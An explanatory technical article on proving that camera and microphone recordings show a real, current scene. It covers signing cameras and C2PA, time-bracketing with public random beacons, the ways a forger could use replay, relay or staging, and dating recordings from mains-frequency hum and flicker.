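# Binding recordings to unpredictable physical signals to resist staged or replayed scenes

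## What a signed recording proves and what it leaves open

Binding a recording to unpredictable physical signals is a way to check that the scene in front of a camera or microphone was real and current, rather than a picture, an old recording or a mock-up. The signals come from outside the recording device. Some already exist in the surroundings, such as small variations in the mains frequency, which appear in the hum of sound recordings and the flicker of filmed lamplight. People add others to the scene, such as a freshly published random number on a card or a lamp whose brightness follows a secret code. A forger cannot know the signal in advance, and so cannot prepare its traces.

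Several makers now sell cameras and phones that digitally sign each picture as they take it, so that anyone can later detect an alteration. The signature only protects against changes made after signing, so other checks are needed to detect whether the scene in front of the camera was staged or replayed.

A camera on a warehouse wall faces a steel door that has to stay shut during a dispute over the goods behind it. An inspector in another city must decide from the recordings whether it did. The inspector is the *verifier*, the person who has to decide whether a recording shows what somebody claims it shows. The camera is a *trustworthy sensor*, meaning that nobody has tampered with it and that it signs exactly the signal that reaches it. The warehouse owner could put a high-quality screen in front of the lens, fill the frame with footage of the shut door, and open the real one. The camera,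 working correctly, would record the screen and sign the result, and the recording would pass every cryptographic check the inspector runs.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has the hash can therefore recognise the file later without keeping a copy.

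A *digital signature* uses a pair of linked keys. The camera keeps the private key inside its hardware and combines it with the hash to compute a value. Anyone can check that value against the public key, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it, which ties the file to the key. Because any laptop can also generate keys, tying the key to a camera requires *device attestation*, in which the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key, certifying that the matching private key is inside a genuine device.

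*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) reports that each camera sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key and records which sensor went into which phone, and its servers check that the sensor and phone match. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* describes this check as a guard against someone taking a genuine sensor out of its phone to pass off fakes.

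A valid signature with a valid certificate establishes which device produced the file and that nobody has changed the file since. Some makers hide the individual unit to protect photographers, so the signature establishes only that some genuine device of that type produced the file. All finished Apple reference images carry the same Apple signature. Mobil's *Omvänd teknik ska göra bilder mer pålitliga* reports that Google's Pixel 10 gives every photo a signature that outsiders cannot link to the photographer or to other photos.

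### Content Credentials and the signing cameras of 2026

Most signing cameras follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Sony. Under this standard, a file carries a *Content Credential*, a signed record of where the file came from and what people have done to it. The record consists of *assertions*, which C2PA's implementation guidance defines as labelled data representing a statement by some actor about the file, such as when, where and how it originated.

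C2PA acknowledges that a signed statement can be false. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, includes the guiding principle that the standard should not judge whether provenance data are "good" or "bad". Validation covers whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and show no tampering. A C2PA white paper (2025) also disclaims any judgment about whether the data are "true". A valid credential for the warehouse video would therefore confirm that the record is intact and belongs to that video, but not that there was a door in front of the lens.

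Apple took a different approach in September 2026 with an opt-in mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, in which the sensor signs the raw pixel values before the phone's software can process them. Apple's servers later turn the signed data into a viewable picture, the "reference image". Apple (2026) argues that C2PA-based systems are vulnerable at any point in the editing chain because they attach their records only after capture. Apple's first requirement for its own system is "semantic authenticity", which means that the reference image must faithfully show what the sensor captured. A photo of a screen fully meets this requirement, so the definition is narrower than the name implies.

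Signed capture is still available only on some devices and in some regions. The Pixel 10 signs every photo in hardware. Apple's photo verification feature was not available in China at launch, and phones in the EU cannot capture reference images, according to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026). According to Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*, Canon ran technical tests with Reuters, then scheduled a C2PA system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for May 2026, at first with two camera models.

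Sony says the 3D technology in its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a display. The system supports only still images, so it can't record an unpredictable code that unfolds over several seconds, which requires video or sound.

### A faulty camera is a different problem

In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Nikon Z6 III cameras, showed that one of them would sign a picture it had not taken. The weakness was in a mode that combines several exposures into one image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) shows the signed graphic, which reads "Hacked by Horshack!" and came from his other camera, on which he had never enabled signing. He then obtained a valid signature for a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully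 Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that this was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of it on a screen.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). It then confirmed that it would revoke every C2PA certificate issued to date (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). After Nikon had switched off its own verification, the false pictures still passed on other checking sites (heise online, *Photo news*).

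This was a device fault. The camera signed pixels that its sensor had never captured, so the signature's guarantee was false. Buchanan (2026) claims in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that Android phones have a comparable weakness. The usual remedy is for the maker to correct the software, revoke the keys and issue new ones, though this can be slow or, for hardware faults, imperfect.

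None of that helps with the warehouse camera. It has no bug to fix, and revoking its certificate would withdraw trust from a device that worked correctly. Apple does check the raw data for fraud, using a neural network to score whether the pixels have the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor. Based on that description, a photographed screen should pass, since the pixels did come from an Apple sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the check also looks for photographed screens, which specialist capture apps have done for some time.

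### Replay, live rendering, relay and staging

Someone can get a signed recording of a fake by playing the fake on a screen and filming the screen with an approved camera. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) called this the "analog hole". *Scoop*, by Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, calls it a recapture attack and rates it as very effective. Succinct, which makes signing software for camera apps, uses the term "physical replay" and includes prints and projections. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised the same objection to Apple's feature in the month it launched.

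These names group together tricks that need different defences. To see how the tricks differ, suppose the inspector can remotely switch a lamp beside the warehouse door on and off at moments nobody can guess. The flashes are a *challenge*, and their effect on the picture is the *response*.

In a *replay*, the owner shows the camera last week's footage of the shut door as if it were live. This deception takes the least effort and is the easiest to catch, because last week's footage does not contain today's flashes.

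With *live rendering*, the owner no longer has to predict the flashes. A computer draws the shut door on the screen and adds each flash as it happens, quickly enough that the inspector doesn't notice the delay. Whether this works depends on how hard it is to draw the lamp's effect convincingly in the time available.

In a *relay*, the owner uses a second steel door in another building, with its own lamp, instead of drawing the scene. A light detector at the warehouse picks up the inspector's flashes, the second lamp repeats them, and the screen shows live video of the second door. Because a real lamp is lighting a real door, the shadows and reflections are genuine, and even a perfect detector of computer graphics would find nothing. But relaying the flashes and video takes time, and the delay may reveal the substitution.

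In *staging*, the owner arranges real objects or events, without needing a screen, so that a true recording misleads. The owner might put a replica door in front of the lens, or leave the real door shut while the goods go out through the back wall. The response to the lamp is then genuine and immediate. Staging also works on sensors other than cameras. If somebody supplies a pollution monitor with filtered air, it will correctly measure clean air. *The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026), a proposal for authenticating photos by their camera hardware, states that staged photographs pass validation and places them out of scope.

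A successful deception of this kind leaves the verifier worse off than an unsigned fake would, because the signature makes the false scene more credible. In the Microsoft review *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call attacks "reversal" when they invert integrity signals, making synthetic content appear authentic or authentic content appear synthetic. A signed film of a screen would fit this description.

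### Where the unpredictable value sits

A *nonce* is a single-use value that nobody could predict before its release, so anything that contains it must have been made afterward. The evidence it provides depends greatly on whether it is in the file's metadata, on an object in view, or in the light and sound throughout the scene.

Apple's system has the phone request a cryptographic time token from Apple's servers every 15 minutes on average and keep the latest. When somebody takes a reference photo, the phone puts that token in the metadata as part of the signed record. Nobody outside Apple could have made the token earlier, so it works as a nonce and sets the earliest possible time of capture. The phone then requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time. Engadget explains that if the earlier token fails verification, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest time because the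 feature did not exist before then.

All this dates the capture, but a token in the metadata is no evidence about the scene, however strong the cryptography. The camera adds the token independently of the image. The owner could play a five-year-old film to the camera this afternoon, and the file would carry this afternoon's token. Even with the lens cap on, the camera would record a black picture with the token present and a valid signature.

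The inspector could publish a random number at noon and have someone display it on a card beside the door. The number has to reach the sensor as light, so a lens cap would block it. Any recording that shows the number must therefore include something from after noon, but that may be only the card. The owner can insert the digits into old footage, or place a real card in front of a screen playing that footage, and the rest of the frame can still predate noon.

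The lamp works better because its light falls on everything in view. It brightens the paint, glints on the handle and throws a shadow behind the frame, and each surface responds according to its colour, angle and distance. A coded noise from a loudspeaker can do the same, since it comes back mixed with the echoes of the room. Both methods spread the nonce through the recording, so a forger has to reproduce the whole response correctly.

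*Coupling* is the term here for how intricately a challenge changes the recorded scene, and so for how hard the change is to imitate. A little algebra shows that it involves more than filling the frame. If nothing in the scene moves and the camera's output is proportional to the light it receives, the brightness at point $x$ and time $t$ is

$$I(x,t) = A(x) + c(t)\,L(x)$$

where $A$ is the picture under the ordinary lighting, $L$ is the picture that the lamp alone would produce at full strength, and $c(t)$ is the code, running between 0 and 1. With a nonce in the metadata, no pixel depends on the code. With a card, only the pixels on the card do. With the lamp, nearly all of them do, and yet the owner needs just two pictures, $A$ and $L$, to compute the right response to every possible code. More lamps help less than one might hope. Light adds up, so $n$ lamps with separate codes require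 only $n+1$ pictures.

A motionless steel door is therefore a poor subject for this test. Coupling becomes strong when $L$ keeps changing, for example because people are walking through the light or because the lamp projects patterns too varied for anyone to photograph in advance. The inspector could strengthen the coupling by asking a guard to walk past the door during the flashes. Even then, strong coupling makes only live rendering harder, because a relay gets the shadows right without rendering them.

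### When, where, and whether the events were what they seem

The inspector's question about the door contains separate claims, and a recording can support one while another is false.

The first question is whether these pictures show Tuesday afternoon. A verifier can bracket a recording between a value published shortly before it and a timestamp made shortly after. But Camera Bits, which makes software for press photographers, says most cameras that sign with C2PA lack timestamps, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). Even a correctly dated file can contain a replay of an old scene, so the value published beforehand can date the scene at the door only if it appears in the picture itself.

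Coordinates in the metadata don't prove that a recording shows the right door. At best, they give the camera's position, and they would be correct even for the warehouse camera filming the screen. Apple's verification does not rely on location, which Gregory welcomes because location data can be inaccurate and can compromise privacy. Without proof of where the scene is, a relay can pass off live footage from the wrong building. To tie a scene to a place, the verifier needs a signal that exists only there, or a response that returns too quickly to have come from a distant scene.

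An authentic recording can still mislead an inspector about what happened. Suppose the recording really shows this door on Tuesday afternoon, shut throughout, but the goods leave through the back wall. A flash code or timestamp won't reveal the removal, because the light and timing are genuine. The inspector would need another sensor that the owner does not control, or a test of the goods themselves.

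## Bracketing a recording between a public random value and a timestamp

To show that the warehouse video dates from Tuesday afternoon, the inspector needs evidence that it was made no earlier and no later than that. *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) calls evidence that a recording is no older than a given moment a *past time bracket*, and evidence that something already existed by a given moment a *future time bracket*. Kidnappers create a past time bracket when they photograph a hostage holding the day's newspaper. The newspaper contains information that they don't control and couldn't have had the day before, so the hostage must have been alive when it came out. An inventor creates a future time bracket when he mails himself a description of his invention. The envelope passes through a postal system he doesn't control and comes back sealed and postmarked,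 so he can later prove that he had the idea by that date.

An ordinary digital timestamp, like a postmark, shows only that a file existed by a certain date. *Digital recording system with time-bracketed authentication by on-line challenges*, a 1998 IBM patent by Bennett, DiVincenzo and Linsker, describes how somebody could exploit this. They could stage and film a scene on Monday, get the file timestamped on Friday, and claim that it shows events from any day before Friday. The patent closes this gap by adding a digital version of the day's newspaper, which shows that the recording was not made before a certain date.

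### From beacon to repository

The newspaper's place goes to a *random beacon*, a public service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times. In the patent's main design, the recording then proceeds as follows:

1. The beacon sends out a 64-bit value every second.
2. Equipment at the scene turns the value into something visible. Half of the bits choose one of about 4.3 billion paths for an infrared laser to sweep across the scene, and the other half set the aim and zoom of a second camera.
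3. The cameras record the scene with the laser moving over it.
4. A computer hashes the newest second of footage.
5. The computer sends the hash to a repository that none of the interested parties controls, and the repository stores it with its time of arrival.

Once the hash is in the repository, nobody has to guard the tape, because any change to it will give a different hash. Courts traditionally rely on witnesses and an unbroken chain of custody, a method that fails if an unscrupulous person borrows the tape for a few days.

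The rule that turns bits into laser paths has to be public beforehand. Otherwise a forger could take old footage and invent a rule under which today's value produces the pattern it shows. The inventors also want rules an ordinary person can follow. In one of their examples, five ones in a row speed up a fan and five zeros slow it down.

The fan ruffles the hair and clothes of a person being filmed. If the person cooperates, the beacon can also determine an action for them to perform. Bennett looks for actions that are easy to do and hard to draw, such as clapping or blowing soap bubbles.

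The patent also applies the scheme to sound recordings and chemical plant logs. For sound, an array of loudspeakers emits loud clicks, which return with the room's echoes. A sound recording contains much less data than a video and is quicker to fake, so the inventors recommend several microphones and a time limit of a few milliseconds instead of a few seconds. For a chemical plant's log, they use the random values to make small changes to the plant's controls within safe limits. A forger would then have to invent readings that respond to each change as the real plant would.

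### Why the two brackets are not equally secure

If the warehouse owner alters the door video on Wednesday, he can hide the change only by producing a file with the same hash that the repository stored on Tuesday. A good hash function makes this impractical. The future bracket therefore depends on the strength of the hash function and the honesty of the repository.

The past bracket has no such backing. If the owner can add the laser's traces to old footage before the hash is due, the fake will match every stored hash. The only obstacle is the difficulty of imitating the effect in time, which Bennett says depends on physics and perhaps on biomechanics and psychology.

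Later technical progress also affects the two brackets differently. The owner had to imitate the laser within seconds on Tuesday, so faster computers in ten years won't help him fake Tuesday's recording. But if somebody has found a way to break the hash function by then, he can make a new file that matches Tuesday's hash. The usual precaution is to timestamp the old records again with a stronger function before the old one fails.

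Bennett designed the scheme for cameras whose makers and operators might be dishonest. A forger who controls such a camera can insert computed pictures directly into the file. A trustworthy sensor prevents this, so the forger has to display the pictures on a screen and film them, which takes additional time.

### Where to send the hash

The operator of a website that publishes whatever strangers send can't promise to keep it forever, because some of it will be libellous or break copyright. Bennett proposes a "hash-and-publish" service to avoid this problem. Clients hash their recordings before sending them, so the service never sees the content. The service then hashes each submission again and posts only the result and the time. A dishonest service could post false times or delete entries, so the client sends the same hash to several independent services and relies on what the majority show.

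Twine, a newer protocol from the University of Colorado and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), links the services' records so that they can be checked against one another. *A Yarn of Randomness* (Palfree, 2024) describes it as a form of decentralised time-stamping. Each participant keeps a chain of records in which every record contains the hash of the one before. The chain also includes hashes from other participants' chains, so anyone who wants to change an old record unnoticed has to rewrite those chains as well.

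The method can also work without a network. For someone who has secretly filmed a war crime and has no post, telephone or internet, Bennett suggests burying the tape and scattering a thousand paper slips printed with a 64-bit hash of it. People who find the slips can later testify to the date. Sixty-four bits would be too few today because a well-funded organisation could search through that many possibilities and make a new video whose hash matches the slips. A full SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters and still fits on a slip.

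### Dishonest beacons

A beacon operator who changes old values is fairly easy to catch, because other people will have copies. Bennett considers it a more serious weakness that outsiders can never be sure the values were unpredictable, since values the operator knew in advance can still look perfectly random. The operator might have already generated next month's values and sold them to the warehouse owner, who could then film the door under the right patterns ahead of time.

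Bennett's remedy is to combine the outputs of several independent beacons with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If beacon A publishes 1011 and beacon B publishes 0110, the result is 1101. Nobody can predict the result without knowing both strings, so it stays unpredictable as long as at least one beacon is honest.

That holds only if B's operator has to choose without seeing A's string. Suppose the owner has old footage showing the pattern 1101, and B's operator is his accomplice. The accomplice waits until A publishes 1011, works out that 0110 will give 1101, and publishes 0110. To prevent this, Bennett has each beacon commit in advance. At every step, the beacon publishes the hash of a new secret string, then the string itself a few seconds later. Users check that the string matches the hash and leave out any beacon that fails.

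The accomplice can still wait to see the other strings and then withhold his own, so that users leave it out, which lets him choose between two results. If the forger needs one particular 20-bit pattern, this raises his chance of getting it from about one in a million to two in a million. Each additional accomplice doubles the chance again, so withholding becomes dangerous only when many beacons are dishonest.

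NIST's draft reference for beacons has since adopted the precommitment. Every value comes with a commitment to the randomness in the next one, so that users can safely combine beacons from different operators.

### A football match as a beacon

Bennett also describes a version for amateurs with an ordinary camera. A live broadcast of sport, news or traffic reports can stand in for the beacon, because nobody knows beforehand what it will contain. Sound is easy to replace, so he recommends turning the television towards the scene so that its changing light reflects off objects there. A person in the picture could also clap whenever their team scores. A recording of an earthquake or a train wreck needs no broadcast, because nobody could have predicted details such as the pattern of collapsed buildings, and anyone can check them afterwards.

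Afterwards the amateur sends copies of the recording to several news organisations or publishes its hash. Bennett expects this to narrow the time of recording to within minutes or hours, compared with a few seconds for dedicated equipment. He argues that even a one-day bracket removes many of the forger's options.

### NIST, drand and CURBy

Of three public beacons whose operators try to earn trust in different ways, NIST's is the simplest. It is still labeled "Version 2.0 Beta". NIST signs and timestamps each value and includes the hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not change an old one without detection. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* states that every value combines the output of at least two random number generators. These safeguards don't stop a dishonest insider from learning a value early, but the reference design allows operators to mix in public outside data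 to show that they could not have computed a value before a certain time.

The drand beacon divides trust among the members of a group called the League of Entropy. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* argues for using a group because an attacker would have to take over only one party if there were a single operator. Each member signs the number of the current round with its share of a secret key. When enough members have signed, anybody can combine their contributions into one signature, which serves as the random value. According to drand (2023), 12 of the 22 members had to sign.

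Dating a recording by a drand value depends on drand's key staying secret, because the key and the round number completely determine every value, including future ones. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who gathers enough shares of the key can compute every future value. Members can exchange their shares for new ones, which makes the old shares useless to an attacker who has too few. But this doesn't change the underlying key, so an attacker who once had enough shares can go on predicting values. Since he can't change the values, he may leave no trace.

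The third beacon, CURBy, is meant to produce values that did not exist anywhere beforehand. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station randomly picks one of two ways to measure its photon, and records the result before a signal travelling at the speed of light could reveal the other station's choice. Over many trials the results agree more closely than any prearranged answers could, so they can't all have been fixed in advance.

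Even this requires some trust. The certificate holds only if nothing travels faster than light, the stations choose their measurements independently of the photon equipment, and the timing, distances and recording are sound. The team measured the distances with a tape measure and allowed for the chance that the building wasn't square. NIST then passes the raw results privately to the University of Colorado, where a program uses the next drand value to turn them into the final value. The university has to commit to the raw results before it sees the drand value, so it can't steer the outcome. But once drand publishes that value, anyone with access to the raw results could compute the final value before the public sees it.

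| Beacon | New value | Length | Who could know it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | every 60 s | 512 bits | NIST insiders |
| drand, default network | every 30 s | 768-bit signature | more than half of the members together, or a thief with the key |
| drand, quicknet | every 3 s | 384-bit signature | the same |
| CURBy, quantum | about every 5½ min, 17 h a day | 512 bits | people with the raw results, shortly before publication |
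| CURBy-RNG, its conventional companion | every 60 s | 512 bits | its operators |

The length of the random value hardly matters here, because a camera can only make out a few dozen bits in a projected pattern. Which trust assumption matters depends on the opponent. A warehouse owner is unlikely to have help from someone inside NIST. In a dispute between governments, one side may reasonably refuse to rely on a beacon that the other side runs, and combining several beacons is then worthwhile.

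Beacons can also become unavailable. CURBy's detectors need extreme cold, and their refrigerators have to recycle for about seven hours a day. In its first 40 days the beacon completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, but one refrigerator fault caused a gap of about 40 hours. Algorand Foundation's *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident* reports that a configuration change stopped the beacon it runs for smart contracts for about 23 minutes. drand's record is better, and its status page showed 100% uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026. But in 2023 drand decided to retire a network, fastnet, within months of its launch because its signatures did not follow the standard. A verifier may need to check a value years later, so it is sensible to store the value and its signature with the recording.

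### The forger's 14 seconds

Suppose the inspector uses 20 bits of each beacon value to light up or leave dark 20 squares, which a projector throws onto the warehouse door. The beacon releases a value at 0 seconds. The pattern appears on the door at 2 seconds, the camera films it until 12 seconds, and the hash reaches the repository at 14 seconds. A forger who learns the value on release then has 14 seconds to produce a false recording. In general the window is

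$$W = a + s + \ell$$

where $a$ is the age of the value when filming starts, $s$ is the length of the filmed segment and $\ell$ is the time it takes to log the hash. Here $W = 2 + 10 + 2 = 14$ seconds.

A trustworthy sensor leaves the forger much less time. He can't give it a finished file, so he has to play ten seconds of false video in front of the lens. Even if he could log the hash instantly, he would have to start filming by the 4-second mark. His head start is therefore $a + \ell$, and after that he has to produce the video as fast as it plays.

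If the inspector can plan the recording, she can wait for a fresh value, so the beacon's interval doesn't matter. If something happens at the door unexpectedly, the latest value may be almost a full interval old, and its age adds to $a$. The longest window is then 17 seconds with drand's quicknet, 44 seconds with its default network and 74 seconds with the NIST beacon. With CURBy's quantum beacon it is nearly six minutes, or about seven hours while the refrigerators recycle. The Algorand outage would have added 23 minutes.

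Stretching one beacon value into a long sequence of patterns doesn't help, because the forger can compute the whole sequence as soon as he has the value. The inspector could send her own random patterns as often as she likes, but then anyone who later relies on the recording has to trust that she didn't reveal them to the owner in advance.

Slow logging is just as harmful. If the camera sends one hash an hour, $\ell$ can approach 3,600 seconds, and the owner can spend most of that hour preparing his film. An attacker may also be able to lengthen the window by learning the random value early. drand's documentation describes an attack in which someone disables nearly half of the members and withholds his own contribution. Only he can then complete the value, and he can use it before anyone else sees it.

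Twenty squares allow $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) patterns, so old footage showing one of them has a one in $2^{20}$ chance of matching today's. This assumes that the owner gets a single try. If he can choose when to submit a recording, he can wait for a match among quicknet's values, which appear every three seconds. The wait averages 36 days, or 52 minutes if he has 1,000 old clips showing different patterns. The inspector should therefore choose the moment herself, or require several patterns in a row from successive beacon values. Five patterns reduce the chance to one in $2^{100}$.

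More bits protect only against guessing, though. As with the coded lamps, the owner can compute any of the million patterns from just 21 pictures of a motionless door, and a four-second head start is plenty of time to do it. The past bracket is more convincing when people are moving through the light, but faster graphics keep reducing the time a forger needs.

### If the sensor already has a secure clock

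The patent allows for cameras that are sometimes offline. Each would contain a sealed module with a clock that outsiders cannot easily reset, and would send its records to a repository once reconnected. If the inspector trusts the clock, the signed capture time shows when the camera made the file, without the public random value or the later timestamp.

The projected pattern is still needed because the clock, like Apple's time token, dates the file and not the scene. The clock makes the pattern a stricter test. The owner can no longer film late and use up the logging time, so his head start shrinks from four seconds to two, and it stays at two even if the camera can't send its hash until the next day.

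Any error in the clock changes that figure. If the clock is five seconds slow, a forger gets five more seconds. Many clocks get the time from public servers, which can be wrong without appearing to be. TechRadar's *Is the Internet's time wrong?* reports that after a power failure at NIST's site in Boulder, some servers might keep answering requests without a valid atomic reference. NIST's *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) says that staff had brought the time scale back to within a few nanoseconds by 21 December.

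Prompt logging also protects against a stolen signing key. A thief who extracts a camera's key in 2027 can sign a fake and date it 2026, but he can't add its hash to the log's 2026 entries. When Nikon revoked all its certificates, a public log of hashes could have shown which pictures existed before anyone knew of the fault.

### Staging inside the window

A replica door passes all of these tests, and shortening the window doesn't hinder the owner because he doesn't need to compute anything. A few seconds is also ample time for a relay to a second door in another building.

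Bracketing makes staging less convenient. The owner can't film the replica once, take it down and use the footage for a month. The replica has to be in place whenever the inspector asks for a recording, and if she asks at irregular times, he may have to leave it standing. An actor can clap or blow soap bubbles on demand, but he too has to be there when the beacon value requires it.

An accurate date on a photograph may not establish when the damage it shows occurred. In one of the patent's examples, a motorist has an accident that wasn't his fault and sends his insurer a photograph of the damaged car, without mentioning that most of the damage comes from an earlier accident that was his fault. The example is meant to explain why it matters to know that something did not happen earlier than claimed. But a bracketed photograph taken after the second accident would be accurately dated and still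 show the old dents. To catch the motorist, the insurer would need another bracketed photograph, taken between the two accidents.

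## Dating a recording by the drift of the power grid

Mains electricity can often date a recording without any preparation, whereas a beacon value has to be brought into the scene with a projector, a laser or a card. The frequency of the supply, which forensic specialists call the *electrical network frequency* (ENF), wanders slightly around 50 or 60 Hz in a pattern that practically never repeats. Microphones and cameras near mains power often pick up this pattern. A *mains trace* is the record of the drift that an analyst recovers from a recording. If the same drift appears in a log of the grid's frequency, the log gives the date and time of the recording.

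The lamps above the warehouse door run off the mains, so the camera may have been recording a trace of the grid's drift. The inspector could use it to check footage from weeks before anyone asked her to investigate the dispute.

### Why the frequency drifts

The mains frequency follows the speed of the generators that feed the grid. It falls when demand exceeds supply, because the extra load slows the generators, and rises when supply exceeds demand. The BBC's *The hum that helps to fight crime* (2012) gives the example of a surge in demand when millions of viewers switch on the kettle after a soap opera. When the frequency drops, the grid's control system draws power from adjoining areas. *Modeling and Analysis of Electric Network Frequency Signal for Timestamp Verification*, by Garg, Varna and Wu, explains that this raises the load in those areas, so the frequency dips there too before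 it recovers.

The swings are small. Heaton (2022), in *How to date a recording using background electrical noise*, gives 49.8 to 50.2 Hz as the normal range in Britain and says that the frequency rarely moves by much more than 0.001 Hz in a second. A simple model describes the drift quite well. If $x_n$ is the deviation from 50 or 60 Hz at step $n$, then

$$x_n = a\,x_{n-1} + v_n$$

where $v_n$ is a random push that nobody can predict and $a$ is the fraction of the old deviation that remains. Garg and colleagues took one reading every 16 seconds from an American socket and found that $a$ was usually around 0.9. At that rate, half of any deviation has gone after about 105 seconds. The frequency is therefore fairly predictable a few seconds ahead and unpredictable ten minutes ahead.

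All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency drift is nearly the same everywhere on it. Great Britain has a single grid, so a log kept in London works for a recording made in Glasgow. Northern Ireland shares a different grid with the Republic of Ireland, and the United States and Japan each have several. The largest European grid serves about half a billion people and the one on the Faroe Islands about fifty thousand, according to *Database of Power Grid Frequency Measurements* (2020).

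### Hum and flicker

The drift gets into sound recordings in two ways. Electromagnetic fields around cables and appliances disturb the recorder's circuits, and some electrical components vibrate and give off a faint hum that the microphone picks up. A battery-powered recorder can capture the hum from a distance, according to The Register's *Met lab claims 'biggest breakthrough since Watergate'* (2010). The hum has a main tone at 50 Hz and weaker ones, called harmonics, at 100 Hz, 150 Hz and so on, which all drift in proportion.

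Video picks up the drift from the flicker of lamps. A lamp brightens whichever way the current flows, so it flashes twice in every cycle, or 100 times a second on a 50 Hz grid and 120 times on a 60 Hz grid. If a camera takes 25 pictures a second on a 50 Hz grid, the lamp flashes exactly four times from one picture to the next, so a camera that exposed each picture all at once would catch the lamp at the same point in its flicker every time.

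Most phone and video cameras, though, have a *rolling shutter*, which exposes and reads the picture row by row from top to bottom. A lamp that dims during the readout leaves a faint dark band across the rows exposed at that moment. With 1,080 rows and 25 pictures a second, the camera takes 27,000 brightness readings a second, more than enough to capture a 100 Hz flicker.

### Extracting the trace

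An analyst first discards most of the samples in a sound recording. Phones commonly store 44,100 a second, and Heaton says about 300 are enough to capture a 50 Hz tone. The analyst then filters out everything outside a narrow band around 50 Hz or one of its harmonics.

The choice of harmonic is a compromise. Some recorders filter out sound below 100 Hz to save space, which removes the main 50 Hz tone but leaves the higher ones. But a man's voice typically covers about 85 to 155 Hz, so speech is more likely to drown out the hum at 100 Hz than at 50 Hz. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) uses the second harmonic for both sound and video, because lamps flicker at that frequency, and halves the result to get the grid frequency.

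The analyst next cuts the filtered signal into overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. Overlapping the frames gives more readings without shortening them, and longer frames separate close frequencies better. Chuang, Garg and Wu (2012), in *How Secure are Power Network Signature Based Time Stamps?*, used 16-second frames, each starting 8 seconds after the last. This gave the strength at frequencies about 0.06 Hz apart, which is too coarse to track a drift that may be only a few thousandths of a hertz.

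The true peak usually lies between two of the calculated frequencies. One can estimate it by drawing a parabola through the strongest value and its two neighbours. If the strengths are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, with $\beta$ the strongest, the peak is away from the middle frequency by

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\alpha-2\beta+\gamma}$$

of the spacing. Suppose the strengths at 99.94, 100.00 and 100.06 Hz are 6, 10 and 8. Then $\delta$ is one sixth, the peak is at 100.01 Hz, and the grid was running at 50.005 Hz. Chuang and colleagues instead averaged the frequencies near 60 Hz, giving the stronger ones more weight.

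Video needs extra work before any of this, because the brightness readings are unevenly spaced. The camera reads all the rows of a picture and then waits for the next one. Row $r$ of picture $n$ was exposed at

$$t = \frac{n}{F} + \frac{r\,T}{H}$$

where $F$ is the number of pictures a second, $T$ is the time the camera takes to read one picture and $H$ is the number of rows. For a camera with 1,080 rows, 25 pictures a second and a readout of 20 milliseconds, row 540 of picture 10 belongs at 0.41 seconds. Nothing at all happens in the second half of each 40-millisecond interval, and the program has to fill that gap with zeros instead of joining the rows end to end.

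The program also subtracts each row's average brightness over time. Otherwise the door, which is much brighter than the flicker on it, would dominate the result. Wyton and Rehman tested these two corrections on videos that came with simultaneous recordings of the power supply. The recovered traces had an average correlation of 0.98 with the supply. Leaving out either correction produced a trace unrelated to the grid.

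### Matching it to the log

The analyst now has a row of frequencies and slides it along the grid's log, looking for the place where the two rise and fall together. The usual measure is the normalised correlation. At each position along the log, let $u_t$ be a reading from the trace minus the trace's average, and let $w_t$ be the log's reading beside it minus the average of that stretch of log. Then

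$$R = \frac{\sum_t u_t w_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2 \,\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

The result is 1 for a perfect match, around 0 for unrelated data and −1 if one always rises as the other falls.

Suppose four readings from a recording are 2, 5, 1 and −4 thousandths of a hertz from nominal, and the log has 3, 4, 0 and −3. Both average 1. After subtracting that, the products add up to 34, and the squares add up to 42 for the recording and 30 for the log, so $R = 34/\sqrt{42 \times 30} \approx 0.96$. If a recorder's clock runs slightly fast or slow, all its readings shift by nearly the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift.

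Matching a real recording takes many more than four readings. Chuang and colleagues matched a ten-minute sound recording against a recording of the mains. Splitting 600 seconds into 16-second frames that start every 8 seconds gives (600 − 16)/8 + 1 = 74 readings. The correlation peaked at 0.86 when the two recordings were lined up correctly.

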